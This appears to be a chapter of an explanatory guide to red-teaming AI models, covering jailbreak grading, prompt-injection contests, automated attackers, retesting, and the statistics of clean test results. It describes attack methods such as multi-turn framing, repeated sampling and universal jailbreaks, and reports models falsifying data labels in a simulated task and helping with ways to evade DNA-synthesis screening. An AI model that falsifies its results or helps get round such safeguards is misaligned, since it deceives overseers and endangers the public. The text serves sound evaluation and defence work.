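The bank's scoping sheet already sets the severity of the displayed balance, but jailbreaks are harder to grade. OpenAI first measures how much forbidden assistance an attack unlocks, then how much worse the model performs under attack. It measures performance because a jailbreak that gets past the refusals is less useful to a criminal if the model can no longer write working code. For cyber-attacks, OpenAI screens a candidate jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench, then runs the full set to help decide the grade.

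An attack can score well on one of the two measurements and badly on the other. It might open most forbidden topics but ruin the quality of the answers, or open a single topic and leave the quality intact. OpenAI gives priority to attacks that work across many requests, but keeps narrow ones on its list if they enable an important step towards severe harm. In biology, it worries less about one reply that slips past one layer, because it reasons that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That reasoning is plausible for a novice struggling in a laboratory, but weaker for cyber-attacks, where a single working exploit may cause much of the damage.

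Developers also have no shared scale for rating jailbreaks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on one. Until developers adopt a common scale, the meaning of "no severe jailbreaks found" depends on the scale each developer uses.

### Report, repair, retest

A useful report lets someone else repeat the attack. It gives the exact configuration, the steps, the number of attempts and successes, the grade and the reasons for it. OpenAI asks its outside testers for complete records of their attacks so that others can repeat them. Urgent findings should go to the developer in an interim report, because engineers may not have time to repair a fault they first learn about in the final report.

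The engineers then choose where to fix the problem. The bank's engineers can remove the fault itself by limiting the records tool. When a harmful answer comes from the model's own knowledge, there is often no tool to limit, so developers retrain the model to refuse or adjust the classifiers, and accept that some attacks will still get through.

In the retest, someone other than the engineer who made the repair reruns the original attack, then tries variants that the engineers have not seen. If only the original attack fails, the repair may have blocked just that wording. The retest must also include harmless requests, since a model can resist every attack by refusing everything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built a test with both hazardous and benign questions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the models that refused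 hazardous questions most often also answered fewer of the benign ones.

GPT-6 Astra followed that pattern. With its safeguards on, it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. In OpenAI's own biology tests of the model without its classifiers, the score for safe handling of severe requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while the score for not refusing benign ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The drop in benign requests answered is small, but a hospital laboratory would notice it.

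After the retest, the team adds the attack to the regression tests. The bank's version should check the tool log, not the wording of the reply, because the wording changes with every model update and the log does not. Regression tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older tests of *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email) because recent models passed almost all of them. A set that every version passes can still catch a bad update, but it no longer shows whether one version is stronger than another.

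### Experts

One way to find problems is to have a domain expert work through a real task. A virologist, for example, poses as someone stuck at a particular point in an experiment, asks the model for help and judges whether the answer would let that person continue. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how employees trained in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned an earlier model by hand in this way. This method mainly takes up the time of a few scarce experts, as it did in Anthropic's biosecurity exercise.

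Experts are good at telling dangerous help from text that merely looks dangerous. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an agent can get past the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. A version of GPT-6 Astra without biological safeguards scored 0.728, against 0.726 for the equivalent version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced the first answer that SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both scoring criteria. The score alone would have suggested a more definite danger, but SecureBio's experts found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, so it remains uncertain whether the method would work in practice.

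Experts cannot test broadly, because they can hold only a few dozen conversations, not a hundred thousand, and each notices what their own field has taught them to notice. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews the outside biology assessments of a later OpenAI model. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found gains and losses, and two leading experts judged the model weak at devising threats. These assessors tested different things, so their findings need not conflict, but a developer that had hired only one of them would have formed a different view of the model.

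### Public contests

In a public contest, the organiser gives people access to several models through a web page, lists forbidden outcomes and pays prizes to those who bring them about. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the largest early example with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models acting as agents. The organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that more than 60,000 of these attacks, roughly 3%, made an agent break its rules. That percentage is a poor guide to a determined attacker's chances, because it mixes beginners' first tries with the work of specialists. The more useful finding was that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

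In a public red-teaming contest, each extra contestant costs the organiser little, though the organiser must still pay for prizes, the models' replies and grading. Contestants try a wider variety of approaches than any hired team could. But they focus on whatever wins prizes and optimise against the scoring rule, so if an automatic judge has a loophole, some will find it before they find a flaw in the model. Organisers also can't safely invite the public to extract weapons instructions. Contests therefore suit harms that a machine can check and that can be simulated safely, such as an agent paying a fictional invoice.

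Since then, Gray Swan has built a fixed test from 1,810 prompt injections used in later contest rounds, held in early 2026. It ran them against OpenAI's models in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks, and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The chance was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. This is progress, but contestants wrote the attacks months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A new contest against that model would probably find attacks that work better.

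### Automated attackers

An automated attacker, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, is a model that writes an attack, reads the target's reply and a grader's score, and tries again with a revised version. It can run at any hour and try more variations than any team of people, and it is well suited to searching for *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Developers can also train the target to resist the attacks that worked.

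One part of OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a chip equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or almost 23 years on a single chip. That estimate covers only the replies of the model under attack, not the attacker's computing. OpenAI also gave much of its internal red-teaming, both human and automated, access to the model's chain of thought and the safeguards' written policies. Outside criminals have neither, so the company's attackers should find weaknesses sooner.

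Automated search is limited by its attacker and its grader. The attacker tends to return to methods that have scored well, and it cannot learn from a harm that the grader fails to recognise. When a developer trains a model against an attacker and then tests it with the same attacker, the result can overstate the model's resistance. On OpenAI's prompt-injection test, which uses GPT-Red, resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of a break-in fell only about threefold. The two tests count attempts differently and use different scenarios, so the exact ratio between these gains is not very informative. Still, if part of the improvement were specific to GPT-Red, we would expect a much larger gain on OpenAI's test than on an outsider's.

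### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks

OpenAI combined these methods before releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to the first figures OpenAI published, in *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts that attacker models such as GPT-Red had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Older models are almost bound to do badly on such prompts, and OpenAI says it expected this. If the cyber set has the same origin, part of the gap between 59% and 91.5% comes from the choice of prompts. Attack success rates are also hard to compare in general. To guard against a model scoring well by memorising its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

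A fixed prompt cannot react to a refusal, so OpenAI also ran attackers that hold a conversation and change tactics. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers too, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Like the fixed tests, these exercises ran the model without the classifiers that protect the public product.

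OpenAI separately tested the model with its safeguards in place. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. None of the known cyber jailbreaks or systematic variations on them produced a working exploit that met the rules of ExploitBench. However, the automated search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and says it is still testing them against new and adapted attacks.

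The four outside organisations, which combined human testers with automation, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI does not say whether its internal team's discoveries would have met those criteria, so the internal and external results can't be compared directly. The internal team also had the chain of thought, the safeguard policies and far more computing than most contractors could afford. A clean result from four capable outsiders with less access is reassuring about ordinary attackers, but less so about someone who steals the safeguard policies or has more time.

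### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra, October to November 2026

One finding about the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, is unusually well documented. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough dates and figures to follow the finding from discovery to retest.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to pre-release variants |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
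| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated launch-candidate configurations |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The variants shared one underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards. One had its biological classifiers turned off, leaving only the model's trained refusals to block requests. Another, the unreleased "railfree" variant, had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals for biology. The rest had the full safeguards of the public product. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

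The model was very capable on these tests. With classifiers off, the first variant correctly answered about 61% of the questions it didn't refuse on a test of practical virology, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. It scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test but lower on two other biology tests. On the DNA-screening test, the railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra's equivalent. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability, but the model had the relevant knowledge, so preventing misuse depended heavily on refusals.

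With the classifiers off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test, compared with 100% for earlier pre-release models under the same conditions. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued to help with methods of evasion. SecureBio judged that this reduced the direct risk, but that someone could use the same help with a dangerous sequence. Such replies are hard to grade because they would count as safe if the test is whether a dangerous sequence got past the screening, but as failures if the test is whether the model refused.

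The classifiers blocked the task every time in every variant with production safeguards, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have reported a perfect score and missed the weakness. SecureBio thought the weakness still mattered, because a jailbreak might defeat the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for vetted users in its trusted-access programmes.

After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant. SecureBio reran the test with the classifiers off, and the variant refused every request. All three configurations with production safeguards also refused every request. SecureBio's summary does not explain how OpenAI changed the model's behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted refusal limits after early tests showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra's, but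 it is unclear whether this was the same change.

The before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that the interim report changed the model, since SecureBio ran the same test with the same safeguards off and the refusal rate rose from 2.1% to 100%. It is weaker evidence that the repair was general, because OpenAI knew which task had exposed the fault, and either a broad or a narrow repair would produce a perfect score on that task. SecureBio also used BioTIER and had its virologists question the variants by hand, which are better methods for distinguishing between the two kinds of repair.

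The schedule left little spare time. SecureBio found the problem in four days, but repair and retesting took another two weeks, and the release followed four days after the final report. If the retest had found a second serious fault, OpenAI would have had to postpone the release or ship a repair that SecureBio had not tested.

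## How much does a clean red-team result prove?

SecureBio's DNA-screening retest of GPT-6.2 Astra came back clean, as did the four outside organisations' search for severe jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. Clean results like these set an upper limit on the *harm rate*, the probability that one use of a system under stated conditions gives a harmful result, but they don't show that it is zero. The limit is lower when there are more independent attempts, and it is useful only if those attempts would have exposed a dangerous system.

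### The limit that zero failures set

Suppose testers send a system *n* prompts, and each prompt independently has the same probability *p* of drawing a harmful reply. The chance that one prompt passes without harm is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean sheet takes extraordinary luck. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which that luck would occur only 5% of the time:

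(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no harm and n is above 30, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this bound whenever a colleague reports no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. For smaller samples, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which Carter and Woolson (2004) derive for small drug trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*.

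AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/520, or 0.6% (the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one prompt in 174). The 95% describes how the test behaves over many uses. If a developer tested twenty models that each fail on one prompt in 174, we would expect one of them to give no harmful replies. A clean result does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe about the model before the test.

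Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because nobody in a small trial was harmed. In their example, up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of a cancer drug lose some hearing, and researchers want to try a second drug that might protect them. If seven patients take both drugs and none loses any hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the new rate is below 31%. That is enough to justify a bigger trial, but not to show that the treatment is safe.

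An upper bound also makes a poor estimate. If the bank's current assistant gave a wrong figure in 0.3% of 100,000 conversations and a new version made no mistakes in 520, a manager who used the upper bound of 0.57% as the new version's error rate would keep the old one, although the evidence mildly favours the new one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in this way. They recommend combining the data with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test, based on everything the analyst knows.

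Their advice is sound for a company's internal decisions, but it's harder to apply to published safety claims because, with zero failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Two standard priors that statisticians regard as neutral give average estimated harm rates of 0.19% and 0.10% after the same 520 clean prompts, and a developer who starts out confident in its model will end up even more confident. The 3/n bound is cruder, but a sceptical reader and the developer will calculate the same number.

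### What a low rate means at scale

A rate that sounds negligible can still produce harm every day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives a harmful reply once in a million queries. At a million queries a day, it gives one harmful reply a day on average. (The paper treats this average as the chance of at least one harmful reply on a given day, but that chance is about 63%, because some days have none and others have more than one.) At a billion queries a day, it averages a thousand.

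Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful replies is below one in a million would take about three million independent prompts without a harmful reply. The 520-prompt test cannot rule out a rate as high as 5,700 harmful replies per million uses.

The figure of 5,700 applies only to uses that resemble the test. AdvBench consists entirely of harmful requests, which most customers never make, so the figure would greatly overstate the harm from a million ordinary conversations. It could also understate the harm from a million attempts by skilled attackers, whose prompts are more ingenious than the benchmark's. Applying a bound to a different kind of prompt from the one tested requires an argument about how the two kinds are related.

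### How far a clean sheet should move a belief

A release committee usually wants to know how strongly a result suggests that a system is acceptable or unacceptable. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the result if the system is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unacceptable by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

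In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this to a 520-prompt test. Say that an unacceptable model has a harm rate of 0.1% and an acceptable one has half that, 0.05%. The ratio for a clean sheet is

0.999⁵²⁰ / 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77

The worse model would pass with no failures 59% of the time, and the better one 77% of the time. The probability of exactly one failure is 30.9% for the worse model and 20.1% for the better one, a ratio of 1.54. A committee that started at even odds would put the chance that the model is unacceptable at 44% after no failures and 61% after one, so neither result should settle a release decision.

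The weak result is only partly due to the rival rates being close together. Even against a perfect model that never fails, the ratio for a clean result would be 0.59, because the worse model passes so often. But a single genuine failure would rule out the perfect model. One reproduced jailbreak can therefore be more informative than hundreds of refusals, because it shows that the model can produce the harmful output under some conditions, unless the grader was wrong. Kaur points out that whether a model can produce a harmful output is a separate question from how often it does, and that directly comparing the strength of the two answers exaggerates the gap between them.

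A clean result is much stronger evidence when the harm is common. The table below shows how many clean, independent prompts Kaur calculates a team would need if the acceptable model always has half the harm rate of the unacceptable one.

| Effect on the odds that the model is unacceptable | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
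| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench has enough prompts that a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate to less than a tenth of what they were before the test. A simpler standard is that a model with a 1% harm rate should have less than a 5% chance of passing, which takes 299 prompts. These figures are for judging one model, and showing that one version is safer than another takes many more prompts.

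How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it should ask for the number of prompts in the bottom row. It could easily get the 915 prompts needed for a common harm, but not the 921,028 needed for a rare one.

Kaur assumes that a team could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and that evidence is useful only if it at least halves the odds. Under those assumptions, a clean result is useful evidence only about rates of roughly 0.0014% (one in 72,000) or higher, however varied the prompts are. A team that could run a million prompts would lower that limit tenfold. Nobody knows which harms fall below the limit, because good estimates of the rates of biological or nuclear misuse don't exist.

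One of Kaur's headline claims is that at a 1% failure rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Here, both results are evidence that the model is acceptable. An unacceptable model would fail on about five of the 520 prompts and an acceptable one on two or three, so a model that fails once looks more like the acceptable one. A clean result is slightly stronger evidence of the same thing, so the claim doesn't mean that a clean result could outweigh a failure found elsewhere.

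The paper is a preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. Its calculations are standard statistics that anyone can check with a calculator, and Kaur traces the basic bound to a 1983 medical article. The paper adds a way to use these statistics to decide, before a red team starts work, what it may claim. It also adds the floor below which larger benchmarks stop helping. The harm rates in the examples are assumptions, so the table is useful for planning but does not measure any real model.

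### Whether the test could have caught a dangerous system

So far, the probability of failure has stood for a property of the model, but a tester only sees failures that the test can provoke. *Discrimination* is a test's ability to separate unacceptable systems from acceptable ones. It depends on how often an attack succeeds against each kind. For an attack that fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − success rate on unacceptable systems) / (1 − success rate on acceptable systems)

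If an attack succeeds against 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A single failed attack therefore cuts the odds that the system is unacceptable to a ninth. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do as much at a 0.1% harm rate. If an attack instead succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system, a failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.1, or 1, and the testers learn nothing from it. This could happen if the attack makes any model write alarming nonsense that the grader marks as harmful. Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the argument, but they show why a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test.

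The opposite problem, an attack that almost never works on any current model, is probably more common in practice. Its failure also has a ratio close to 1. When OpenAI replayed known cyber jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra, none worked, but this was weak evidence of safety because OpenAI also searched for new ones and found some.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If the researchers recorded only deaths, the results won't show nausea even if patients had it.

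To check whether a test can detect danger, a team needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra had something close to one, because the same test had already caught the unrepaired variant. The control works less well if the tested model recognises the test and behaves differently from the control.

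The success rate on acceptable systems is harder to measure because a team would first need a system it knew to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for this rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how well the test distinguishes acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

### Prompts that are not independent

The bounds above assume independent trials, but red-team prompts are rarely independent, because benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one of 25 versions of a fictional-doctor story, it will probably refuse the other 24, so those 25 refusals are weaker evidence than 25 refusals of unrelated prompts.

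Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per family and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly.

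According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that four of 328 test prompts drew a reply worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than replies. From these figures, a reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of risky prompts. But users receive replies, and the share of harmful replies cannot be calculated from the published figures. One of the four prompts drew a bad reply about half the time, and the card gave no count for the other three.

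The hardest case is a skilled human attacker who adapts each attempt based on the last. A hundred prompts in one such campaign count as a single trial, because they all depend on the attacker's skill and choice of approach. An independent repeat needs another attacker, or the same procedure started again from the beginning.

Four outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra and found no severe jailbreak. If we count them as four independent campaigns, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, on the chance that a fifth organisation of the same ability would find one. The true chance may be far lower, since each organisation probably tried several unrelated approaches, and OpenAI's own testing is evidence too. But four teams are too few to support a strong claim by themselves, even if they sent thousands of prompts.

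### When two attack success rates can be compared

Developers often cite attack success rates to claim that a new model is safer than an old one, and researchers use them to claim that a new attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the published numbers often can't support such claims. A rate measured on one set of prompts is only an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the threat model, which must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and what resources they have. They consider a comparison meaningful if the two quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the tests measure them accurately (measurement validity).

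To explain the condition of conceptual coherence, they describe a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept that comparison, but they found an equivalent in AI research. One study reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. The new attack drew 392 replies to each request, varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one to be judged. The older attack drew one reply per request. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies have a 98% chance of including at least one that is.

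Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact. Still, researchers who claim that a jailbreak is clever should first show that it beats asking the same question 50 times.

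The same problem can change how models rank. Angell and colleagues tested small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. These larger figures call for some caution, because an automatic judge that wrongly flags just one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if every reply were safe. The models also lacked the classifiers that protect commercial products. But one reply per request is clearly a poor measure of what a persistent user could obtain.

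Measurement validity fails if the prompts don't represent the harm. The 160 supposedly harmful requests in the earlier study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no provider's policy is likely to forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would have scored as dangerously weak even though it was mostly being helpful.

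Validity also fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose half of all attacks actually succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On model A it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. On model B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Model B looks less safe, although attacks succeed equally often against both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

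Their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that only aims to find a harmful output, since one confirmed example proves that the output is possible. It does apply to OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on cyber jailbreaks, where the choice of prompts may have favoured the newer model. Gray Swan's comparison of the same two models is sounder in this respect, because the attacks came from outside contests and each model faced the same number of attempts. Readers would still need the judge's error rate on each model to be sure of the size of the gap.

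### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A count of clean replies leaves out how likely each prompt was to draw a harmful one. If a model refuses two prompts, one might have had a 2% chance of drawing a harmful reply and the other a one-in-a-billion chance, yet each adds one clean result to the total. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses these differences in probability to predict failures that a test was too small to show.

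They first measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many replies, or they can compute the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model. Then they look at the riskiest queries only. Let Q(n) be the probability that just one query in n exceeds. They found that Q(n) grows with n in a regular way, close to

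−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts this kind of pattern under fairly general conditions.

In an invented example of the extrapolation, a team tests 1,000 queries and ranks them by risk. The query at the top 1% has a one-in-10,000 chance of drawing dangerous instructions, and the query at the top 0.1% has a one-in-1,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of those chances are 9.2 and 6.9, so going ten times further into the tail multiplies the figure by 0.75. If the pattern holds, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a figure of 5.2, or a 0.6% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a figure of 3.9, or about a 2% chance. No tested query had a chance near 2%, and the team may have seen no harmful replies.

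Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error often meant a small absolute one. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

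Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because that takes less computation than estimating the chance of any useful answer. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. The pattern held for many but not all substances, and the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

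The method assumes that queries after release come from the same population as the test queries and that users do not adapt. This is reasonable for an honest customer who phrases a health question unusually, particularly if the developer draws its test queries from earlier use, but not for a jailbreaker who studies each refusal before trying again. The fit also uses ten data points, so one unusual query can change it.

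The other difficulty is how far the forecasts must extrapolate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes testing a few thousand queries and predicting the worst case among millions. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion daily uses would mean extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but they have no evidence at that scale because checking would require generating the queries the method is meant to avoid.

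Measuring each probability now takes fewer replies. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, drawing samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for the change. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity while it runs, and collect replies from that version. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply one time in ten, and the original gives it one time in 10,000. Each harmful reply then counts for a thousandth. Among 500 replies there would be about 50 harmful ones, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Direct sampling would usually have found none in 500. In their tests, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

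They also used it to measure the effect of wording. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one-in-eight-million chance of answering harmfully. Another model then reworded the question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the worst rewording had a 28% chance of getting a harmful answer. The one-in-eight-million figure is uncertain because the brute-force check of 10,000 replies could not confirm anything so rare, but the gap is still far too big to be noise. A safe result for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the same request is safe in another.

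Importance sampling requires the model's weights, so in practice developers can use it on their own models, while outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. A contractor with only chat access can still estimate elicitation probabilities, but has to send the same prompt thousands of times.

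## Why can a system that passed its red-team still fail in use?

A red team tests one version of a system for a limited time and can report only on the attacks it tried. After release, more people use the system, for longer and for purposes the team never considered. The system may also behave differently when nobody is testing it. The 3/n bound on the harm rate doesn't account for these differences, because it relies on the tests resembling real use.

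### Testers stop and attackers carry on

The bank's red team has 300 hours to attack its assistant. Suppose the bank has two million customers, and one in a thousand spends half an hour trying to trick the assistant. Together they would spend 1,000 hours, more than three times what the red team has. This comparison exaggerates the attackers' advantage, because most of those hours would go on crude tricks that the team has already tried. But customers can share tricks that work, and they can keep trying after the team's report is due on 15 February.

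Outside testers of the largest models may have only days. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo partly made up for the short time by running many tests by computer. In one simulated research task, Apollo ran the model 10,000 times and caught it falsifying data labels in 17 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100 runs. Three days is enough to repeat a prepared test thousands of times, but it leaves little time to read the results, suspect a new problem and build a test for it.

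A developer's red team has advantages an ordinary attacker lacks, such as access to the safeguards' written policies. Developers can fairly cite these advantages in the first weeks after a release, but the argument weakens with time because next year's attackers will be able to write attacks with stronger models than any that existed when testing ended.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

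On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for safety testing that criticise the common habits of sending single prompts and counting refusals. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of the company's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, so that each question responds to the previous answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

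Counting refusals can also mislead, because a model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score even though a person in crisis needs sympathy and help in reaching other people. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic calls declining to engage in such a case "itself, a failure". The company wants developers to measure harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together.

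Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tried both kinds of test on 15 commercial models. It sent about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
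| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Nova 2 Lite ranked below the Claude models on single prompts but first on conversations. The conversation ranking is also imprecise. If each conversation counts as one trial, Cisco had fewer than 100 trials per model, so a model with a true rate of 10% could easily score anywhere from 4% to 16%. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 18% to 73% is far too large to be that kind of noise. We should expect some increase, since a conversation gives the attacker several chances. But all three Amazon models did better in conversation, so the two tests must measure partly different weaknesses.

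Settings also matter. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result in the group, 88%, with its reasoning mode off, and turning the mode on cut the rate roughly in half. Reasoning was off by default, so anyone who tested the model with it on would have tested a safer product than the one most people were using.

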